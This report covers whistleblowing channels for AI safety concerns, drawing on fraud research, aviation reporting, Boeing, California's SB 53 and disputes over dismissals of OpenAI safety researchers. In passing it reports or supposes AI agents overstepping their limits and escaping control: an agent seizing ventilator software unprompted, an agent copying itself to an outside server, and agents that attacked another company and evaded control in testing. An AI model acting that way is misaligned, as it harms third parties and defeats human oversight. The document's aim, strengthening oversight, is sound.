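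An AI company can use a garbled survey, which randomly changes some answers to protect respondents, to check whether employees are using its anonymous mailbox. If the survey suggests that 5 per cent of 3,000 employees, or 150 people, have felt pressure to alter a safety test, but the mailbox received only two reports about it that year, the directors can infer that few of those employees are using the channel.

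## What studies show about reporting channels

Companies whose employees use internal reporting systems heavily tend to face fewer lawsuits afterwards, and tips uncover more frauds than any other method. There is reasonable evidence that protecting people's identities leads more of them to report. Much less is known about how directors treat anonymous reports, because a journal retracted a prominent experiment on the question. Most of this research concerns fraud and workplace misconduct. Aviation's reporting system is the closest parallel for AI safety, but nobody has measured how many accidents it has prevented.

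### Why more reports can be a good sign

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has and what share of them employees report. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its employees report half of them, while another has 200 and its employees report a tenth. The first receives 50 reports and the second 20, so a director who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that the first company has more problems.

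Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies. They summarise the results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies with more reports were sued less often, the opposite of what we would expect if a high number of reports mainly reflected serious problems. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system, which is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six companies do.

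| Period | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

U4, an anti-corruption research centre, reports that the version published in 2020 also linked more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

The companies that used their reporting systems most were also older and more profitable. Companies whose accounts showed signs of manipulated earnings and companies whose rules protected managers from shareholders used the systems less. Stubben and Welch could not tell whether heavy use of the systems prevents manipulation or whether companies that manipulate their earnings neglect to promote them.

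The same doubt applies to the lawsuits. Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* notes that larger and more profitable companies can afford better governance, and good managers may encourage reports while avoiding lawsuits for other reasons. Every company in the study already had a reporting system, so the results compare heavy use with light use and cannot show what happens when a company first sets one up.

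Even so, the study should change how directors interpret reporting numbers. When Boeing's board heard in December 2023 that employees were using the internal reporting platform less, it had more reason for concern than reassurance.

### Frauds found through tips

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about frauds people commit against their employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and suppliers 11 per cent.

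Organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000 and found the fraud after 12 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Hotlines may not account for the full difference in losses, because all 18 anti-fraud measures in the survey were associated with lower losses.

| Measure | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% |
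| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% |
| Employee support programmes | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% |

Employee support programmes seem unlikely to limit fraud more than a hotline does, especially as organisations with such programmes took just as long to detect it. Well-run organisations probably tend to have both support programmes and lower fraud losses. Size also distorts the comparison, because 85 per cent of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 24 per cent of smaller ones, and the smallest organisations had the highest median losses.

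ACFE's way of collecting cases is another problem. Each member described the largest fraud he or she had investigated since January 2024, and ACFE counted only completed investigations with an identified culprit. Undiscovered frauds are therefore missing. Cases that began with a tip may also be overrepresented, because a complaint is a common reason to call in an investigator.

On ACFE's figures, employees were only about a fifth more likely to submit a useful tip if their employer trained them to recognise fraud. Of the employees who submitted one, 71 per cent worked for an employer that provided this training, and 67 per cent of all the organisations in the survey provided it. ACFE claims that trained employees are more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, but it bases this on the 71 per cent alone.

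Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees, so detection was slowest where the culprit had the most power over colleagues. After a fraud was discovered, someone alerted the board in only 25 per cent of cases. Many of these frauds were probably too small to need directors' attention, but the figure shows that a tip can expose a fraud without the board hearing of it.

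Frauds found through tips had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 6 months for those caught by surveillance or monitoring. An AI company that can detect misbehaving agents automatically should not wait for an employee to notice them.

### Whether anonymity brings more reports

Many studies have found that employees are more willing to report fraud if they can do so anonymously, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In a typical experiment, participants read about a colleague who is stealing from the company. They are randomly told either that they can report it anonymously or that they would have to give their names, and then they rate how likely they would be to report. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but participants risk nothing by saying they would report.

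People tend to overestimate how likely they are to report wrongdoing. In a Dutch experiment that the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange published in 2012, a researcher asked students to persuade friends to join a study that was clearly unethical. He then left each student alone with forms for reporting the study anonymously to an ethics committee. When the psychologists described the situation to 138 other students, about 65 per cent said they would report the study. Of the 149 students who faced the situation, about 9 per cent did.

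Far fewer students reported the study than had been predicted, even though the form did not require a name. The psychologists did not test a version in which students had to identify themselves, so their results don't rule out that anonymity helps. An AI company that surveys employees on whether they would report a dangerous model should expect far more to say yes than would report it.

The hard garbling experiment in Bangladesh gives better evidence because workers disclosed real harassment. But they were answering a telephone survey, while most people who use an anonymous mailbox have to start the conversation themselves.

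How much people appear to value anonymity depends on which reports are counted. NAVEX's data come from formal reporting systems and cover every kind of complaint, including rudeness. At the median organisation, 55 per cent of reports are anonymous. ACFE's survey covers just the tips that uncovered fraud, and only 14 per cent of those were anonymous. Many of the whistleblowers in that survey went to someone they knew, most often their direct supervisor.

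Neither figure shows how many people would have stayed silent if they had been required to give their names. A company with many offices could find out by opening an anonymous mailbox at a randomly chosen half of them and comparing the number of confirmed problems in the two groups a year later. It would also need to count reports made to supervisors, because the mailbox might attract people who would have spoken anyway.

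### How directors treat anonymous reports

An anonymous channel does little good if the people who receive its reports ignore them. Hunton and Rose (2011), in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, described an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members assessed an allegation that executives had falsified the accounts. The directors supposedly found the allegation less credible, and assigned fewer resources to investigating it, when it was anonymous.

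This result is unreliable. James Hunton produced the data for the audit committee experiment and did not supply evidence that they were genuine. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2015), nobody could confirm that the data were valid. In 2014, Bentley University, where Hunton had worked, found compelling evidence that he had fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. Bentley's ethics officer concluded that all of his research at the university "must now be considered suspect", as Retraction Watch later reported. Jacob Rose, his co-author, told Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) that he had initiated retractions of several of their joint papers himself.

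The claim is still in circulation although the paper was retracted. The Journal of Accountancy article that recommends anonymous channels also states that audit committee members considered anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to spend resources on them. This closely matches the retracted finding, so the statement should not count as separate support.

The claim is still plausible, because people generally trust messages less when they don't know who sent them, and a director can't judge the experience of an engineer who sends an anonymous warning. But it is a guess, and nobody knows how large the effect is.

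Records from reporting systems offer some indirect evidence on whether anonymous reports deserve less trust. NAVEX says that investigators confirm online reports at a higher rate than telephone reports, although online reports are much more often anonymous. People who report online can also attach documents, which may make their reports easier to confirm. Still, the finding gives directors no reason to dismiss a report merely because it is anonymous.

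A board could easily test whether its directors treat anonymous warnings differently from signed ones. Before a training exercise, the facilitator could give half the directors a signed warning about a model and the other half the same warning unsigned, then ask each director how many days of investigation it deserves. With ten directors the result would prove little statistically, but the discussion afterwards would probably be useful.

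### Why pilots trust aviation's reporting system

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported this to their airline, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. United's reporting system had no way to pass the warning to another airline.

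The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with the FAA's money, and a report goes through it roughly like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes what happened. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
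2. NASA's analysts read the report and can call the reporter if something is unclear.
3. They remove identifying details and return the strip to the reporter, who keeps it as dated proof of having filed.
4. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it. Anyone can search the public database of reports, which does not contain names.

This is a compromise between confidentiality and anonymity. The analysts know who the reporter is just long enough to ask questions, and after that NASA has no name to disclose.

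People who report also benefit directly. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report with NASA within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty, provided the pilot has a clean recent record. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA's system thus rewards people for admitting their own mistakes, whereas employees who use a company hotline are mostly taking a risk to accuse someone else.

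People in aviation have submitted well over a million reports, which is good evidence that they trust the system but much weaker evidence that it prevents crashes. Flying became safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better engines, collision warnings and training, and there is no otherwise similar country without such a system to compare with. Because the reports are voluntary, a rise in reports of one kind of error does not show that the error has become more common.

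An AI company could copy parts of this design. It could send reports to an outside organisation with no say over anyone's career and let that organisation question the reporter before deleting their name. It could also promise not to punish an engineer who promptly admits having skipped a test by mistake, since the person who knows most about a skipped test is often the one who skipped it. A company acting alone could not create a way for developers to learn of each other's near misses, which is the part of the design that would have saved the TWA flight.

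### Why Boeing's employees doubted theirs

Some Boeing employees doubted that they could safely use the company's reporting programme, Speak Up. After more than 250 interviews, an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture reported in February 2024 that there were practical reasons for this distrust. Boeing had several reporting systems, and employees were unsure which to use and when.

The panel also examined the unit in which Boeing's engineers approve aircraft designs and parts on the FAA's behalf. These engineers sometimes have to refuse what their own company wants. Boeing had reorganised the unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salary decisions and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Both are hard to challenge, because a manager can nearly always give another reason for a small pay rise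 or a low ranking.

These findings come mostly from interviews and surveys, so they show why people distrusted the system but don't measure how often someone kept quiet about a real hazard. They also suggest that making Speak Up more anonymous would have solved only part of the problem, because an engineer who refuses to sign an approval does so openly and needs protection from the person who sets her pay.

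After the door plug blew off in January 2024, Boeing said that submissions to Speak Up, its employee reporting channel, rose by about 500 per cent. Managers had urged employees to use it, and employees had just seen what could happen if problems went unreported. Conditions in the factories are unlikely to have worsened that much in a few weeks, so most of the rise probably came from problems that employees had previously kept to themselves or mentioned only to a supervisor.

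### False reports, dead ends and buried warnings

Executives often worry that an anonymous channel will fill up with false or trivial complaints. IZA World of Labor, which summarises research for policymakers, lists employees' misjudgements among the drawbacks of internal whistleblowing. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, investigators fully or partly confirm 44 per cent of the allegations they resolve. The other 56 per cent are not all malicious, since they include honest mistakes and true claims that nobody could prove.

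The share of reports that investigators confirmed varied widely by subject. Across all the organisations combined, it was 69 per cent for product quality and safety, 64 per cent for health and safety, 32 per cent for discrimination and 16 per cent for retaliation. Retaliation is harder to prove than a product fault because it requires evidence of a manager's motive, whereas an inspector can examine the product. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that employees invent retaliation claims, though they may well conclude from it that complaining is pointless.

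The number of reports is manageable for most companies. The median organisation receives 1.65 a year for every 100 employees, so a developer with 3,000 employees could expect about 50, or one a week. Only 0.69 per cent of reports concern product quality and safety. If the developer's reports followed the same pattern, it would receive one of these about every three years. An AI company would probably get more, since its employees talk about safety constantly, but important warnings would still be rare.

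Reports that investigators cannot follow up are a bigger problem than false ones. NAVEX leaves cases closed for insufficient information out of its confirmation rate, which can make a channel look more effective than it is. Suppose a company receives 100 reports, closes 50 because it lacks information, and confirms 22 of the rest. Its confirmation rate would be 44 per cent, although it confirmed only 22 per cent of all reports. Directors should ask how many cases were closed for this reason and how many of those were anonymous, since anonymous reporters are the hardest to reach.

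A reporting channel can also help a company keep a problem quiet instead of fixing it. According to IZA World of Labor, one advantage of internal reporting is that it can keep accusations out of the media, where they might lower the share price and lead to lawsuits. This benefits the public only if the company then fixes the problem, since a company could also avoid a lawsuit by quietly paying off an injured customer and changing nothing.

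In the best outcome study, Stubben and Welch interpret fewer lawsuits as a sign that managers learned of problems early and dealt with them, which is probably the main explanation. They also found no evidence that heavy use of internal reporting systems went with more reports to regulators. But lawsuits, settlements and reports to regulators all measure trouble for the company, so they would miss harm that outsiders never traced back to it. Directors can guard against this gap by asking what the company changed after each serious report, and by having someone outside the responsible team check that the change was made.

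### When the concern is a forecast

Most of the quantitative evidence on reporting channels concerns events that had already happened. A fraud leaves records, and an investigator can eventually establish whether someone took the money. An engineer at an AI company may instead warn that a model will probably escape its test environment if the company gives it internet access. The engineer isn't accusing anyone of breaking a rule, and there may be no proof unless the company goes ahead.

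The usual categories, "substantiated" and "unsubstantiated", work badly for warnings about disasters that may not happen. Suppose ten engineers each warn of a different disaster and correctly estimate its probability at 10 per cent. On average, nine of the disasters will not happen, so nine engineers will look like alarmists even though all ten were right to speak. A company that judged its reporting channel by how many warnings came true would teach employees to wait until they were certain.

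Investigators should judge a forecast by its reasoning and by whether it could change a decision. For the warning about internet access, they could ask which test results support it, what experiment would strengthen or weaken it, and whether the company could run that experiment before the planned date. If they decide to go ahead, they should record why and what result would lead them to reopen the case. The safety committee could check that record whenever new test results arrive.

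Aviation's experience with reporting applies better to AI risk than research on fraud does. Many reports to NASA describe events that did no harm, and they are valuable because of what they reveal about a future accident. But a pilot who nearly hit a mountain can describe a particular approach on a particular day. A researcher who thinks that a new training method will make models more deceptive may have only a few odd results and an argument, and other competent researchers may disagree. The person who first reads such a report therefore needs enough technical knowledge to tell a serious argument from a vague fear, while people who staff fraud hotlines rarely need that kind of knowledge.

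The findings about who reports probably apply to AI companies with little change. Customers and suppliers provided nearly a third of the tips in ACFE's survey, which suggests that AI companies should open their channels to contractors, business customers and outside evaluators as well as employees. A contractor who labels training data or a customer who runs thousands of agents could notice a danger that nobody inside the company has seen.

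## Reporting channels at AI companies and the laws behind them

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report illegal conduct, so they do little for an engineer who warns of a disaster before anyone has broken the law. California tried to close this gap in September 2025 with SB 53, which protects some employees who warn of a catastrophe. The law also requires the largest AI developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors what employees report.

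### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

AI employees had complained about the gap a year earlier. When Daniel Kokotajlo left his research job at OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, putting at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

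That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns. They also argued that whistleblower law did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

An anonymous channel would not have solved Kokotajlo's problem, because he wanted to speak publicly under his own name. But an exit agreement like his also affects people who stay. An employee who knows that criticism could later cost her a lot of money has little reason to believe that the company welcomes it now.

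### Who can report under SB 53, and what

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to provide an anonymous reporting channel. In January 2026, LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only one such developer from public information, OpenAI. The number has probably risen since, because developers keep training larger models.

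The law gives the channel to "covered employees", meaning those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious AI incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. But a narrow reading would cover only part of the safety team, and a court may have to decide which reading is right.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's safety and transparency rules. Among other things, these require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than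 $1 billion of property, because a model did one of three things:

- gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out some serious dangers. If a criminal gang directs a model to attack a power grid, the second category does not apply, because people are controlling the model. LawAI points out that a model could also cause hundreds of deaths in separate incidents without meeting the definition.

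### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 sets a lower standard for using the anonymous channel than for suing over retaliation.

| | Anonymous channel | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Who must provide it | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| What the employee must believe | In good faith, that her information points to a danger or violation | With reasonable cause, that it discloses one |
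| Who receives the report | The company, which shares it with officers and directors | The state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem |
| What she gets | A monthly update on the investigation and the company's response | The right to sue |

An employee reports in good faith if she honestly believes what she reports. Reasonable cause also requires facts that support the belief. Suppose an engineer finds a log in which an agent copies itself to an outside server, and she reports it without reading the first page, which identifies the log as part of a planned drill. She acted in good faith, but a court might find that she had no reasonable cause because she did not check. LawAI notes that in that case, SB 53 would not protect her from retaliation if the company breached her anonymity and punished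 her.

The channel's lower standard is sensible because a company should want to hear honest worries before anyone can prove them. But the gap hurts people who forecast dangers more than people who report fraud, since a forecast usually rests on weaker evidence. A company could close the gap itself by promising not to punish anyone who uses the channel in good faith.

### What directors receive, and when

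At least once a quarter, the company must share the channel's "disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. The wording suggests directors should see the reports themselves, not just a count of closed cases, although the law does not specify how much detail they must get. LawAI considers the requirement one of the law's strengths because it also lets the board oversee the channel.

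SB 53 requires companies to update directors only quarterly, so directors will eventually hear of a warning but may not hear in time to act on it. Suppose directors receive their update on 31 March, an engineer reports a hazard on 2 April, and the company plans to release the model on 7 May. The engineer should get her first monthly update a few days before the release, but the company could wait until 30 June, almost eight weeks after the release, to tell the directors.

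Under an exception in SB 53, a company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, but this part of the law does not expressly forbid the company from doing so. At Barclays, the monthly summary that went to Jes Staley included an anonymous letter about him. SB 53 would not require a developer to send its chief executive such a summary, but a careless compliance department could still do so. The exception also does not mention the accused person's deputies, who may be just as keen to find the author.

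### One hazard, two employees

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on an employee's job. A large frontier developer in California lets a hospital group try an unreleased agent on a copy of the group's network. The agent takes over the software that runs the ventilators without being asked. A safety engineer sees this in the logs, and a sales employee running the demonstration sees it on the screen. Both reasonably believe that the model could kill more than 50 patients if released. Managers still plan to release it, and so far nobody has broken a law.

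| Whom she tells | Safety engineer | Sales employee |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected only if she reports a broken law |
| A safety colleague with authority to fix it | Protected | Protected only if she reports a broken law |
| The anonymous channel | Can use it | Can probably use it, but only to report a broken law |
| The attorney general | Protected | Protected only if she reports a broken law |
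| A director | Unclear, because the law does not name directors as recipients | Unclear, even if she reports a broken law |
| An outside evaluator, the hospital or a newspaper | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |

The engineer is a covered employee, so SB 53 protects her when she reports the danger itself. The sales employee almost certainly isn't covered, so she has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects all employees but only when they report illegal conduct.

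The sales employee gains protection if the company breaks its own published framework. For example, if the framework promises a review of the safeguards before every release and managers skip one, a large developer has violated SB 53. She can then report the skipped review to her manager or the attorney general. But she has to know the framework well enough to notice the breach, which is a lot to expect of someone in sales.

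Neither law protects contractors, so a contractor running the same demonstration would be worse off. LawAI suggests a court might treat a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee. SB 53 also does not protect the outside evaluators whom developers increasingly bring in.

If the company dismisses the engineer, she must show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This favours the employee, because few managers could meet that standard with an invented reason. Anonymity makes her case harder, because she will have to persuade the court that someone knew or guessed that she had written the report. An employee who wants both anonymity and legal protection could keep dated proof of her anonymous report, as pilots do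 when they report to NASA.

### How strong the protection is

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 for retaliation. That is 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer and 1 per cent of the $1 million maximum for breaking SB 53's transparency rules, so the fine is unlikely to deter these companies. A lawsuit might, because an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees. A judge can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up.

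A report may not lead to any action, even if the employee who made it is well protected. LawAI argues that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger breaks no law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything. The engineer in the hospital case could therefore keep her job, and the company could still sell the model. If the danger breaks no law, the directors who read her report may be the only people with clear authority to stop the launch.

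### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's general whistleblower law is broader than SB 53. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and protects people who report a significant danger to even one person. A salesperson at an AI company in New York may therefore have better protection for reporting an ordinary safety hazard than one in San Francisco. The European Union's whistleblower directive extends protection to whistleblowers' family members. Such protection would matter in the San Francisco area, where a researcher's spouse often works for an AI company too.

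The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress, would protect more people than SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The salesperson and the contractor in the hospital case could probably both use that last category, even if the company had broken no law.

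Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November. It mainly prohibits retaliation, so it would do less than SB 53 to ensure that directors hear a warning.

Another federal bill could weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most capable models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the wider legislative package would override state laws on how companies build models, and that this provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The office of one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, said that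 federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms, but whether its whistleblower chapter would survive depends on what Congress finally passes. Without that chapter, employees could lose the anonymous channel unless the new federal law required one.

### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. She had objected to a risky product launch a few weeks earlier and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

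Sayidali and colleagues see the case as part of a pattern, but the timing of the dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation. Safety executives object to launches as part of their job, so a dismissal at almost any time would come soon after an objection. Sayidali and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody can prove a dismissal was retaliation.

An anonymous channel would probably not have protected her, because colleagues would have recognised her arguments. SB 53 might not have helped either, because harm to children who use a product does not easily fit its definition of catastrophic risk.

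### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

Much more is publicly known about the dispute over three OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had urged AI companies not to build models that do more of their reasoning where humans can't see it. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing down AI development so that safety research can catch up.

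*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR investigate the attack. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site.

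OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by advocates for AI whistleblowers, that OpenAI had signed the White House accord two days earlier.

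OpenAI and the researchers disagree on most of the important points. The table draws on the Journal's report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Korbak's post in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Subject | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The main reason | Each broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
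| Signal | OpenAI had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| Contact with evaluators | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group | Korbak says that talking to METR was his job |
| An executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason; she had asked it to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it |
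| Safety concerns | OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising them | Korbak believes that his concerns were the real reason |

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's directors and its Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its safety researchers speak freely with the wider field. They wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that they agreed with the recommendations. They also mentioned a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" without saying what it was, according to their statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends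 firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Each account has a weak point. OpenAI says it normally keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish the details. But that would not explain why, as the researchers say, OpenAI gave them no written account of what they had mishandled. The researchers' firmest denial is about sharing secrets with outsiders, but OpenAI's first statement also accused them of breaking rules on "accessing and handling" information. They may have broken such a rule without leaking anything, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because they were troublesome.

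OpenAI also had reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of one of the company's engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

Some critics distrust OpenAI's account because of an earlier case. In April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner denies leaking and says OpenAI used the allegation as a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi finds this claim credible. If Aschenbrenner is right, even reporting directly to the board could put an employee's job at risk. But a disputed case from 2024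 is weak evidence about what happened in 2026.

### What the October dispute shows about anonymous channels

None of the three researchers is known to have used an anonymous channel. They raised their concerns openly, and Balesni discussed his proposal with a senior executive and a director. The dispute therefore cannot show whether OpenAI's channel works or whether anonymity would have saved their jobs.

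An employer can identify an anonymous reporter while investigating something else. If security staff ask an employee to unlock her personal phone, they may find the case number or a draft of her report. She can avoid this by keeping nothing about the case on the phone, but the October dismissals suggest that deleting messages can itself look suspicious.

The case also exposes a gap in SB 53, which does not count an outside evaluator as a protected recipient, even if the developer invited the evaluator in. AI safety researchers often take their worries to outside specialists, who may understand a technical warning better than a manager does. If an employee tells METR about a dangerous test result, her protection depends on what the developer's contract and policies allow. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules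 would help honest employees and make it easier to recognise a pretext.

The dismissals may have made other employees less willing to speak. Korbak says colleagues told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear is plausible whichever side is right, because OpenAI's employees do not know what would get them dismissed. Thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons for the dismissals that it cannot share, but argues that it still has to convince its staff that safety advocacy was not a reason.

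Only months before, in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower development. Wang guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of frontier developers' staff. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI's tolerance of such posts supports its claim that it accepts criticism. But signing a general letter with a thousand others is much safer than reporting a specific hazard alone, so the letter is weak evidence that employees would use a reporting channel.

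The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but OpenAI included METR among the embedded evaluators it announced in November.

### Warnings that executives had already heard

Directors can learn more about reporting channels from another case, although it attracted less attention. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their letter. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

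If this account is accurate, employees' warnings about the danger reached people with the power to act. It is not publicly known whether they also reached the directors. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from Congress. They asked the company to answer eleven sets of questions by 13 November, including whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

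OpenAI announced on the same day that its new monitors, when run on records of the attack, flagged it more than 30 hours in advance. The result suggests the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring, although an attack is easier to catch after studying it.

In this case, SB 53's quarterly rule could have mattered more than anonymity, because the employees were apparently willing to speak to executives directly. If they had reported through the company's SB 53 channel, OpenAI would have had to share the warning and its response with directors within about three months. The directors could then have learned that executives had put the launch schedule first, though possibly too late, depending on when the employees spoke.

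It is less certain whether the employees could have used the channel. They would have needed to believe in good faith that poor monitoring created a catastrophic danger, or that OpenAI was breaking SB 53, for example by misleading the public about how well it monitored its tests. Before July, few people would have predicted that OpenAI's agents would spend a weekend attacking another company, let alone cause $1 billion of damage.

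California made a similar accusation in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards and ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state also claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, while admitting that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

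If the state is right about the subpoenas, regulators will depend heavily on employees to tell them which documents to ask for. SB 53 protects covered employees who do so.

### What a company's own policy can add

SB 53 sets a minimum, and a developer can offer its employees more. The easiest improvement would be to open the anonymous channel to all employees, contractors and embedded evaluators, and to accept reports of any serious hazard, however many people it threatens. The salesperson in the hospital case could then report what she saw without first identifying a rule that was broken.

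The policy should also list the outside organisations that employees may speak to and what employees may tell them. If security staff already need a director's consent to trace an anonymous reporter, they should also need it before asking to see the personal phone of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern. Real leak investigations could still go ahead, but someone outside management would have heard the reason for them.

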